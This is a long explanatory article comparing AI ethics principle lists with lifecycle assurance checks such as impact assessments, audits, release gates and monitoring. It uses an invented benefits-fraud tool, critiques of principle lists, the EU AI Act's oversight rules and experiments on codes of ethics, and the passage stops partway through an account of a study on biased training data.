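# AI Ethics Principles and Lifecycle Assurance Checks, Compared by Their Effects on Deployed Systems

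## What AI ethics principles and lifecycle checks are

AI ethics principles are published statements of the values that people should respect when they build or use artificial intelligence, such as fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. Companies, governments, professional bodies and charities have issued many of them since about 2016. These statements set out aims but do not specify how to meet them or what happens to those who fail.

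A lifecycle check is a procedure for examining an AI system at one stage of its lifecycle (design, data and training, testing, release, use or eventual withdrawal). If the check finds a problem, it should lead to a correction. Checks overlap with principles because they need criteria, which often come from a list of principles. In the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), principles are the "what" that AI systems should achieve, and checks belong to the "how".

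Advocates of ethics principles and advocates of lifecycle checks both hope to leave the people an AI system affects better off than they would otherwise be, but whether either approach does so has to be tested empirically.

### What is in a principle list

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a good specimen. The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and its recommendation was the first standard on AI that governments agreed among themselves. It contains five principles:

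- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy counted among them
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

A short passage explains each principle, mostly in "should" statements. Under transparency, for instance, the organisations that develop or run an AI system should give the people it harms enough information to challenge its output. The information should be "meaningful" and "appropriate to the context", and readers have to work out what those terms mean for a given system. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD now counts 47 adherents. Adhering is a political commitment, and OECD recommendations are not legally binding.

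An expert group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which came out a few weeks earlier. The guidelines contain seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The group also wrote questions for verifying each requirement, let organisations try them out, and in July 2020 released the final version as a checklist developers can use to assess their own systems.

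*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 prominent lists of AI ethics principles, which ranged in length from 75 words (Microsoft's) to 108,092 (from the engineers' association IEEE). Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21.

Counts of the lists that existed by then vary with who counted and what they included. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency came up in 73 of the documents and fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84. These figures also overstate the agreement, because the researchers grouped many different ideas under each heading. "Justice and fairness", for example, includes non-discrimination, equity, accessibility and the right to redress. Other early surveys used smaller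 samples. A table in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists one from 2018 with 27 documents and one from 2020 with 36.

The largest of these counts, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), came later and collected 200 documents, 129 of them from 2017 to 2019 and 61 from 2018 alone. It covered only five languages, so 200 is a minimum. It classed 98% of the documents as guidance without legal obligation, and found practical tools for applying the principles in 2%. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in nine literature reviews, which covered transparency and accountability throughout but gave few detailed descriptions of what an organisation should do. Critics such as Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, think the lists are too vague to guide action.

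### One system, from design to withdrawal

An invented example illustrates the difference between a principle and a check. A city benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year and has enough staff to investigate 1,000. It wants a tool that ranks claims by how likely they are to contain an error, so that investigators can start at the top. An investigation freezes the claimant's payments for about six weeks, even if the claim has no error.

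One real tool of this kind is Smart Check, which the City of Amsterdam described in the Dutch public register of algorithms. It used 15 data points to pick out social assistance applications that might need further investigation, and an employee then looked at each one.

**Design.** The office has to decide what the tool will predict. "Claims that contain an error" and "claims that investigators chose to open in the past" sound similar but can produce very different rankings. A fairness principle that the tool should not discriminate applies to both options, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. The check at this stage is an impact assessment, a written review of whom the system could harm and what the organisation will do about it, made before anyone builds or uses the system. The benefits team might write down that single parents' households change often, that a model could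 flag frequent changes as suspicious, and that someone must measure how the tool affects single parents. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of such methods by a British research body, assessments typically identify and rank risks, plan remedies and later monitoring, and communicate the results. The remedies can include not building the system.

**Data and training.** The tool learns from old investigation files. If investigators used to look harder at single parents, the files will contain more errors by single parents even if single parents made no more than anyone else. Privacy and fairness apply here, as does the OECD's call for traceable datasets. The office could check for this by investigating a random sample of claims and seeing whether the same pattern appears.

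**Testing.** Under the robustness principle, the tool should function appropriately, and an audit defines what that means for this tool. An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria. The auditors may be insiders, hired outsiders or uninvited outsiders, such as journalists. An auditor could run the tool on the random sample, where the right answers are known, and compare how often it picks out sound claims from different groups.

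**Release.** After an audit, someone has to act on the findings. At a release gate, a named person or body must approve the system before it goes into use, and can refuse. The office might decide in advance that the director will refuse if the tool flags one group's valid claims more than 1.5 times as often as another's. The accountability principle supports this, since someone should answer for the system's proper functioning, but it doesn't specify who must approve the release or what disparity is too large.

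**Use.** A tool that passed its tests can get worse as claimants and rules change. Monitoring means measuring the system's behaviour and effects after deployment, with set conditions for correcting or withdrawing it. Each month the office counts how many investigations in each group found nothing wrong. If the gap between groups exceeds the limit two months in a row, staff go back to choosing claims by hand. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that it is hard to tell when a system has changed enough to need a new assessment, so organisations often add a fixed date for one. Transparency matters at this stage too, because claimants can hardly contest a ranking if they don't know that a tool produced it.

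**Withdrawal.** Under the OECD's definition of the lifecycle, the decision to retire a system can come at any point while it is running. For the benefits office, a check at this stage would establish who can switch the tool off, what happens to investigations it has already triggered, and how long the office keeps the records claimants would need for an appeal.

None of these checks has any force if the office can ignore the result without consequence. Enforcement means that someone with the power to do so penalizes a failure to meet a requirement. For example, a regulator might fine the office, or a court might order it to stop. Some laws now require checks of this kind.

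### Where assurance fits

Assurance is the broadest of these terms. It means gathering and judging evidence that a system meets stated requirements, so that other people can rely on it. This evidence can include impact assessments, audits and monitoring records. The word comes from accountancy, and Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) apply that field's distinction between audit and assurance to AI in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. An audit verifies a company's statements, while assurance also covers the processes that produced them. For the benefits tool, assurance would mean interviewing the people who chose the training data as well as testing the rankings.

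The term "audit" has no settled meaning. Kim and colleagues use it only for examinations of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and associate it with compliance and punishment. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats audits as external scrutiny, but it found that some methods labelled "audits" are what others call risk or impact assessments. Who carries out the check matters more than its name. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) states that the developer, the organisation using the system or a third party can all provide assurance, but a developer has reasons to be lenient with its own product.

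### Four levels of evidence

Suppose the benefits office skipped most of this, started using its tool, and hired an auditor a year later. Evidence that the audit worked could come at four levels.

1. **Someone carried it out.** The auditor examined the tool and delivered a report.
2. **It found something.** By the auditor's estimate, 9,500 of the year's claims were sound, 1,900 of them from single parents. The tool had sent 285 of those 1,900 to investigation (15%), against 456 of the other 7,600 (6%).
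3. **The system or a decision changed.** The developers removed the data on household changes and retrained the model. The following year, with the same number of claims, the tool sent 171 single parents with sound claims to investigation (9%).
4. **Affected people fared better than they would have without it.** Fewer single parents lost six weeks of payments than would have lost them if the auditor had never come.

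The fourth level requires comparing what happened after the audit with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same system and the same people without the audit. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, so any figure for it is an estimate. The drop from 285 to 171 does not establish that the audit spared 114 people, because 285 is the count from the year before.

Suppose every benefits office in the region introduced a clearer application form that same year, and the rate for single parents fell from 15% to 10% at sister offices that used the same tool without an audit. At 10%, the audited office would have wrongly investigated 190 single parents. The audit then accounts for 19 of the people spared, and the form probably accounts for most of the rest.

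Even the figure of 19 depends on the sister offices being a fair comparison. The audited office may have volunteered because its managers were already worried about single parents and would have fixed the problem anyway. Assigning audits at random would address this, because with enough offices the audited and unaudited groups would be similar on average. The office also still runs 1,000 investigations a year, so each investigation of a single parent that it avoids is replaced by one of another claimant, who may also have done nothing wrong. An evaluation that followed only single parents would miss that.

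The same test applies to lists of principles. Suppose the city council adopts the OECD principles, a developer notices that using the data on household changes conflicts with fairness and removes it, and fewer claimants lose payments than would have without the list. Each step is possible, but each needs its own evidence.

### Why counting checks is not enough

The first level is the easiest for organisations to report. A ministry might announce that its departments completed 400 impact assessments and audits last year, but every claimant could still be as badly off as before. The auditors may have used a weak test, a good report may have gone unread, or the developers may have fixed a version of the model that never went live. The count will also rise if departments buy more AI systems, so more checks could accompany more harm.

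The UK government's roadmap puts the country's AI assurance market at over 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024, but describes the quality of what they sell as "currently unclear". It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves result in harm, in which case a check using one of those tools might be worse than no check.

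Counting the problems an audit finds is better, but it can understate the audit's effect. If the benefits tool's developers know an audit is coming, they may remove the data on household changes beforehand. The auditor then finds nothing, even though the audit has done some good. A careless auditor could also report no problems. Only a comparison with similar systems that faced no audit can distinguish the two cases.

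Kim and colleagues define the effectiveness of an evaluation method as the extent to which one can establish a causal link between using it and getting the desired effects. They tried their own method on two real systems, a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence, of the second level, that the method identifies problems particular to each system. They are unusually open about not trying to show that a better process causes better outcomes. They take this as a widely accepted premise, and say that testing it rigorously would need long studies across several fields. The premise is plausible, but someone deciding whether to pay for assurance would mostly want to know whether it is true.

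Amsterdam's Smart Check got further than most. Testing revealed bias and the city revised the tool, but some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot and the city scrapped it, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In the register, the city had also asked a harder question, whether this way of working was better for the people of Amsterdam. Answering it would also require knowing how applicants fare when caseworkers choose the files themselves, since caseworkers can be biased too.

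## The argument that principle lists do not bind anyone

The best-known argument against relying on principle lists compares AI with medicine. Medical ethics has used four broad principles since the 1970s: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The European Commission's expert group based its 2019 AI guidelines on four rather similar ones. Mittelstadt doubts that broad principles will help AI developers behave well, even if they have helped doctors, because medicine's principles relied on four kinds of support. AI development lacked all four when he was writing in 2019.

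### What medicine has and AI development lacked

Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, even when they disagree about treatment. The doctor also has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. The benefits tool's developer has the city office as its customer, and the claimant whose payments stop is not part of the deal. A private company's main legal duties are to its shareholders. Mittelstadt concedes that hospitals have budgets too, but he thinks strict regulation keeps them from putting those budgets ahead of patients.

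This part of the argument still holds. Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must legally weigh the interests of the people the company affects as well as profit. But under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to do so, so a claimant whose payments were frozen could not.

Medicine also has a long history of learning from its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. After each scandal, the profession could state more exactly what a good doctor does not do. AI developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams and may never see the effects of their decisions, so it is hard to establish what a competent developer would have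 done differently.

AI has had scandals since then, but they have not produced a comparable code. In August 2020 a British algorithm for predicting school exam grades turned out to be highly discriminatory, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, called it a "mutant algorithm". Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, object that this blamed the algorithm and ignored the design decisions behind it. Organisations can now seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it covers how an organisation runs its processes and doesn't describe a good AI developer in the way that medical codes describe a good doctor.

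The third support is a set of proven methods for turning principles into daily practice. A doctor at the bedside rarely reasons from "autonomy". She follows a consent policy that a committee derived from the principle and that later cases have tested and revised. Each step from principle to policy involves a new decision, so agreement about the principle does not carry over to the policy. In 2019 Mittelstadt found plenty of methods for building values into technology, but researchers had mostly tried them in universities, where people have more patience for ethics than they do in companies working to deadlines. Many more methods have appeared since, without a matching increase in evidence that they work. In 2026 Kim and colleagues still had to assume that a better process leads to better outcomes.

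Legal accountability has changed the most. A negligent doctor can face a lawsuit or lose her licence. The main professional bodies in computing, the ACM and the IEEE, can only expel a member, who can then carry on working. Mittelstadt thought stronger mechanisms for AI were unlikely in the near term. Five years later the European Union adopted its AI Act, which includes large fines for organisations rather than individual developers. Mittelstadt's proposal to license the people who develop high-risk AI, perhaps starting with police facial recognition, has not become normal practice.

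One of the four premises has partly stopped being true, another is in doubt for lack of evidence, and the other two look much as they did. How much this matters depends on which of the four conditions makes doctors behave well, and the comparison with medicine can't settle that. AI laws could make up most of the difference between the two fields if doctors behave well mostly because they can be sued, but fines will do less if doctors behave well because they want what the patient wants. Mittelstadt also grants that principles have not been an unqualified success even in medicine. His argument gives good reason not to expect much from a list on its own, but it doesn't show that lists do nothing.

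### Vague, conflicting or unpunished

Critics of principle lists make at least three complaints, often together, about different faults that need different repairs. They say that the lists are too vague for anyone to break, that the principles conflict and come with no rule for choosing between them, and that nobody faces consequences for ignoring them.

The most visible weakness of principle lists is their vagueness. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) uses the example of the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian list under which AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. AI helps people communicate and trade, but its computing adds to carbon emissions, so the same system could pass or fail depending on which creatures are considered. The term "sustainability" is just as vague, since even the oil and gas industry promotes AI as a way to achieve it. A company can define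 such words to fit its existing product and then claim to comply.

Defenders of guidelines answer that critics have picked the worst examples. One detailed set of guidelines breaks seven principles into more than 70 requirements, some of them tied to a particular phase of development. A requirement also only needs to be clear enough for a non-philosopher to judge whether a developer has met it, and doesn't need to contain an engineering solution. This is a fair reply to Munn, who confuses the difficulty of building a value into software with the difficulty of checking for it. But the detailed guidelines still contain phrases such as "appropriately balanced", so two reasonable people could disagree about whether the developer of a given system had complied.

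Critics also complain that breaking the principles carries no penalty. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but Munn points out that the council would have had no power to veto or halt a project. *A Hippocratic Oath for Mathematicians?* quotes the research group AlgorithmWatch, which listed 173 sets of guidelines and saw "a lot of virtue signalling going on and few efforts of enforcement". O'Hara (2026) still observes in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* that there is "no legal demand to be ethical".

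A small survey by Morley, Kinsey and their co-authors gives some idea of what legal force adds. In it, 54 people who work on AI reported which principles their companies claimed to follow. Privacy and security came top, at 41%, and autonomy and solidarity came last, at 7%. The researchers' explanation is that data protection law forces companies to pay for privacy, whereas nothing forces them to pay for solidarity. That seems plausible, though privacy may also be easier to turn into engineering tasks. The respondents came through social media and mailing lists, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry, and companies may not follow the principles they claim to.

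### Why a fine would not settle a conflict

Penalties could make companies take a rule seriously, but they don't determine what the rule should be. The benefits office from the earlier example shows why that is difficult to decide. Of its 10,000 claims, 500 contain an error. Suppose a random sample confirms that single parents make more errors, because their circumstances change more often. Their 2,100 claims include 200 with an error, compared with 300 among the other 7,900. The tool ranks all the claims by likelihood of error, as accurately as it can, and the office investigates the top 1,000.

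This finds 259 errors. As before, it freezes payments for 15% of the single parents with sound claims and 6% of the other claimants with sound claims. The council finds the gap unacceptable and tells the office to equalise the two rates. The office drops the 160 lowest-ranked single parents on its list and investigates the next 160 claimants from the other group instead. The dropped claims contain 27 errors, and the replacements contain only 8.

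| | Most errors found | Equal rates for sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 259 | 240 |
| Sound claims frozen | 741 | 760 |
| Single parents' sound claims frozen | 15% | 8% |
| Other claimants' sound claims frozen | 6% | 8% |
| Investigations of single parents that find an error | 29% | 37% |
| Investigations of other claimants that find an error | 24% | 20% |

With equal rates, the office finds 19 fewer errors, and 19 more people needlessly lose six weeks of payments. Someone who cares about accuracy will therefore prefer the left-hand column. Someone who cares about equal treatment will probably prefer the right-hand column, although it contains a new inequality. The office now finds errors in 37% of its investigations of single parents and 20% of its investigations of other claimants, who could object that it is investigating them on weaker grounds.

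Better engineering would shrink these gaps, but it would have to be perfect to remove them. Let *p* be the share of a group's claims that contain an error, *t* the share of those errors that the tool catches, and *f* the share of sound claims that it flags. The share of investigations that find an error is then

*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must also differ between them, unless the tool never flags a sound claim or never catches an error. The office can treat the groups equally in one sense or the other, and "fairness" can mean either.

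Suppose a regulator can fine the office a million euros for using a tool that is inaccurate or unfair. The office will worry more, but it still won't know which column to choose. The regulator could make the rule exact by naming a measure and a limit, such as equal rates for sound claims. But exact rules can still conflict. If a second rule requires the office to find at least 250 errors, it can't obey both with this tool and 1,000 investigations. It will pay the fine whichever rule it follows, so someone has to decide which rule takes priority.

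The same problem arises in criminal sentencing and defence, where far more is at stake. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, asks what decision-makers should do when accuracy, privacy, non-discrimination and transparency conflict, using algorithms that help to sentence offenders as the example. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, examined American and Australian guidance meant to put principles for military AI into practice. They conclude that neither the principles nor the tools can identify the right balance in a given case, and that choosing a different metric leads to a different moral result. Where the guidance gives no answer, researchers, developers and operators who may have no training in ethics make the decision.

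Defenders of guidelines can reasonably reply that no single measure of fairness suits every use, so a high-level principle can state the value and leave the measure open, provided that the guidelines require developers to choose a measure, act on it and disclose it. Guidelines can also suggest an order of priority. For example, accuracy might rank above explainability in a hospital but below it in policing. Under a disclosure requirement, the benefits office would have to publish its choice of column, and claimants could at least argue about it. That would be better than the office making the choice without noticing, but it would not protect the single parents if the office chose the left-hand column and disclosed it.

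### Do the lists make things worse?

Some critics think non-binding lists of principles are harmful, because companies can use them to keep binding rules away. This is usually called "ethics washing", after greenwashing, and it means a show of ethics that protects a company's reputation while its products stay the same.

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, offers two examples as evidence. In the first, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed at a conference how ethical the company was. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and by Wagner's account she blamed the British government for this. The second is the European Commission's plan to base its ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so Wagner asks why the Commission didn't just apply it to AI. By restating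 rights as ethics, he argues, the Commission turned them into "potential" rights that nobody could claim in court. Wagner would still take an ethical framework seriously if it met six conditions, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law.

According to Hagendorff, company guidelines could delay regulation by suggesting to legislators that the industry can govern itself. Companies can also point to their membership of bodies such as the Partnership on AI, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, when politicians start talking about regulation. Google did call for more concrete laws, but he found its demands vague. Rességuier and Rodrigues make a related argument in *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* (2020). They think ethics can have force of its own, but that relying on principles leaves it open to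 manipulation, especially by industry, and that it is a poor substitute for law.

The most direct testimony comes from inside the European Commission's group of 52 experts. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 23 of the members came from companies, and that industry representatives succeeded in removing the principles that the draft had treated as unalterable. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, confirmed the result in his slides for an event at the European Parliament, writing, "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more" (Metzinger 2019). He later accused industry of cultivating ethical debates "to buy time", and Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on proposals for the text, agreed. Yet in the extract from his newspaper article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the group's guidelines a compromise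 he is not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

This is good evidence that companies weakened one document and had a motive to prefer ethics to law. It is harder to establish that the lists delayed regulation, because that depends on what legislators would have done without them, and none of these critics compares places or periods with and without lists. In the European Union the delay can't have been very long, since the Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years after the guidelines came out. Critics could reply that the law might otherwise have come in 2019.

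Munn goes furthest, calling the lists dangerous as well as useless because in a "zero-sum world" they take money and expertise away from better work. He has some evidence that they are useless. In one study he cites, researchers interviewed people at five companies involved in AI development. All of them thought ethics was important, but all answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. He also cites an experiment in which a code of ethics made no measurable difference to developers' decisions. He gives no figures for the claim about resources, and a philosopher who spends a year on a government's AI principles would not necessarily have spent it auditing algorithms instead.

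Munn's own proposals weaken the charge further. He wants transparency, audits, accountability and more contact with the groups that AI harms most. As defenders of guidelines have pointed out, many of the lists already ask for all of these. He also wants lawsuits and fines, which are a substantial addition, but they support enforcing the lists more than abandoning them. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, worries about this kind of overreach, where justified attacks on company ethics turn into contempt for ethics in general.

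### Principles as a starting point for checks

Even if principle lists can't guide a developer directly, they may still be useful as a basis for more detailed rules. Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, compare them to a constitution, which doesn't itself regulate medical appliances but provides the foundation for laws that do. The comparison explains why the principles can be vague. But a country with a constitution usually also has a parliament to write the detailed laws and courts to decide which right gives way in a conflict, while a company that adopts a list of principles typically has neither.

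Morley and her co-authors had earlier looked for tools that might fill the gap, and sorted them by principle and stage of development. They judged almost all of the many tools they found either too flexible or too strict. The flexible ones let developers pick whichever definition of fairness suits them, while the strict ones impose a single definition where society has not agreed on any. Many tools can also reveal a problem, such as a biased dataset, but offer little help in fixing it. Developers tend to treat the tools as one-off tests, so a company can include ethics in its business case and then remove it during coding, before release. There was little evidence that any of the tools made AI systems easier to govern, and the researchers warn that a tool could do harm by making a company complacent.

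They conclude that evaluation has to happen at least three times. A team should ask before building whether it has chosen the right system to build, during development whether it is building it in the right way, and after release whether it still works as it should. Several of them worked for Digital Catapult, a British technology centre that offers start-ups a similar ethics framework, and another chaired its ethics board. The framework starts from five principles, restates them in plainer terms, turns those into questions for developers and ends with practical software tools. The design is sensible, but it is not evidence that the framework works.

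Their later survey suggests why even good tools can go unused. Although 91% of respondents thought ethical design very important, only 13% thought the executive team should bear some responsibility for it. Fewer than two-thirds were confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern, and the same was true of being heard and of having time to think about ethics. The biggest shortages were in practical resources, such as ethical design specifications, which 28% wanted and 13% had used. About 24% wanted codes of conduct and about 20% had used them, so people who build AI seem to have roughly as many codes as they want.

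A more modest defence of principles is that they can help justify an audit's criteria to people who don't already accept them. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) shows how this could work. It borrows the assurance case, a structured argument that safety engineers use to show that, for example, an aircraft is acceptably safe. The top-level claim is that a particular system is ethically acceptable in a particular setting. The narrower claims below it are drawn from the four principles of medical ethics, with transparency in a supporting role, and each is broken down further until it rests on a piece of evidence.

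For the benefits tool, the principle of justice might become the claim that no group bears an unfair share of the mistakes. That claim might be supported by a narrower one, that the tool stays within the office's release limit of 1.5, with a test on a random sample as evidence. An outsider could then challenge any step, for example by arguing that the sample is too small or that 1.5 is too generous. Porter and her co-authors set a demanding standard for the top claim, that nobody the system affects could reasonably object to its use. They try out the method only on an imaginary robot taxi service, which shows how principles can organise an audit but not whether anyone would be better off. The principle explains why the office should have a limit, but even with this method people still have to argue about the number.

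### From a guideline to a law

The strongest reply to the argument that principle lists do not bind anyone is that some principles later became law. One of these, human oversight, came first among the seven requirements in the European expert group's 2019 guidelines. The guidelines described several ways to arrange it, such as having a person take part in each decision, supervise the system as it runs, or decide more generally when to use it. A company could adopt any of these or none without penalty.

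In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a discussion document on possible legislation. Two ethicists from the expert group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. The AI Act followed in 2024. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. Another clause requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that fails in these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm.

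The Act answers the complaint about the lack of punishment, at least on paper, although it phases in its duties over several years and lets each country decide how far to fine public bodies such as the benefits office. It also partly answers the complaint about vagueness, because the duty is more specific than the guideline was. An inspector can check whether the tool has a way to override a ranking, but whether oversight is "effective" is still a matter of judgement, for instance when a caseworker has the power to reject a ranking and has not done so in a year. The clause does not help in choosing between the two columns of the table.

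It is less clear that the guidelines led to Article 14. The Act's preamble refers to them and lists the seven requirements, so its drafters clearly used them. But the idea of human oversight is older. European data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions about people since 1995, and since 2018 it has given people a right to human intervention in many of them. Legislators could have arrived at something like Article 14 without any ethics guidelines.

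State scoring of citizens was one of the red lines Metzinger had wanted in the guidelines. The final version mentions it only as a concern, but the AI Act bans certain forms of it. The law is therefore stricter than the list on this point, which is equally hard to reconcile with the view that a weak list leads to a weak law and the view that the law simply put the list into effect.

Mittelstadt wrote in 2019 that the principled approach could be called a success if AI ethics led to a unified legal framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. The AI Act is a unified framework that draws partly on AI ethics, but its duties resemble the safety rules for lifts or toys. Under such rules, a manufacturer must make a product safe enough to sell, without owing its users anything like the loyalty that a doctor owes a patient.

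## Experiments on codes of ethics and reminders

The dispute over lists of principles depends partly on whether people who build software make different decisions after reading one. Researchers can test this by showing a code of ethics to a random selection of developers and not to others, but few have tried. Probably the best-known experiment, which Munn cites against the lists, used a code written for the whole computing profession rather than one specific to AI.

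### The ACM code experiment

The ACM intends its code of ethics to be "a basis for ethical decision making". *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it works as one by giving 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Six of the dilemmas came from a question-and-answer site for programmers and three from an older study of business students. The other two resembled recent scandals. In one, a developer could take company code home, as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo had done before leaving for a rival. In the other, a developer could write software that cheats an emissions test, as Volkswagen had done with its diesel cars.

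Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of 29 students and 49 professionals that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and gave them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other 34 students and 56 professionals only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

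The ACM code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' responses to any of the 11 dilemmas. Whether or not they had seen it, 84% of professionals would stay late at the office rather than take the source code home. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the ACM code, 21 were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't. The researchers also tracked whether students had opened the full ACM code or spent at least 30 seconds on the company's page. Excluding the two who had done neither did not change the result.

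This is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds, because the experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect. Suppose that half of the professionals would choose a given action without the code. For an experiment with groups of 49 and 56 to have an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be about

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/49 + 1/56)) ≈ 0.27,

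or 27 percentage points. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For the students, the figure is about 35 points. A code that moved one professional in ten to a better decision would be well worth having, since a code costs almost nothing to hand out, but this experiment would have noticed it only about one time in six.

These figures are also too optimistic, because the researchers tested each dilemma separately and used a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. If the code affected only one of the 11 dilemmas, the gap among professionals would have to be about 36 points for the study to detect it. The widest gap was 21 points, on a dilemma about intellectual property, where 71% of professionals with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same action. In a single comparison, a gap like that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but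 with 22 comparisons across the two samples, there was roughly a 40% chance of at least one such gap even if the code had no effect. Among students, the gap on the same dilemma was 2 points in the opposite direction.

All participants, including the comparison group, had read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what a specific code adds to a general statement. The general statement may already have influenced their answers. Participants also said only what they intended to do, with no deadline or manager pressing them to do otherwise. The experiment meets the first of the four levels of evidence, since participants did receive the code. It looked for the third, a changed decision, and didn't find it.

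After the dilemmas, 19 of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. The response counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students were willing, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases might influence developers more than codes do, which would fit Mittelstadt's point that medical ethics developed in response to scandals. However, students who follow such news may have been more cautious to begin with. A proper test would show the story to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

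### Corporate codes of conduct

Research on company codes of conduct, which long predate AI principles, is more favourable. McNamara and colleagues list eight earlier studies of simulated decisions in other fields. Six, including a 1979 laboratory experiment by Hegarty and Sims, found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code. The other two, including the study of business students whose method McNamara's team copied, found no significant effect. This count is not decisive, because it ignores each study's size and rigour, and because journals are less likely to publish studies that find nothing. Harrington found in 1996 that codes did little to stop information systems staff from misusing computers, for example by writing viruses or committing bank fraud, and that staff members' tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect.

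In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, Kaptein and Schwartz (2008) reviewed studies of whether business codes work and found conflicting results. They blame inconsistent definitions, weak data and methods, and a lack of theory. For example, one study might count a code as effective if employees know its contents, and another only if fewer employees break the rules.

How a company uses its code of ethics seems to matter more than whether it has one. *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) examined the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers embedded it in the organisation. Together with whether a code existed, these factors accounted for 32% of the variation in observed unethical behaviour. Having a code accounted for very little by itself, and codes were counterproductive under some conditions.

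Kaptein's outcome is closer to real conduct than an answer to a dilemma is, but the 32% figure measures association. Managers who take a code seriously probably discourage misconduct in other ways too, and their staff might behave just as well without the code. The finding therefore concerns the third level of evidence but doesn't establish whether the code itself made the difference. If the association is causal, it suggests that a company needs to do more than publish AI principles on its website.

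### Reminding engineers about biased data

The field experiment in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) resembled real AI development more closely. About 400 engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Each algorithm then predicted the scores of 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew, which gave 8.2 million predictions.

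The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups, which received:

- biased training data and no further help (the control group)
- representative training data
- the biased data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the biased data, the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples

In their pre-registered plan, also called *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" that over-represented people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. To test for discrimination directly, they also gave the algorithms pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

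Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with representative data made less biased predictions, and about a third of that improvement came from their greater effort. They worked longer hours and responded more to incentives, presumably because an extra hour of work achieved more.

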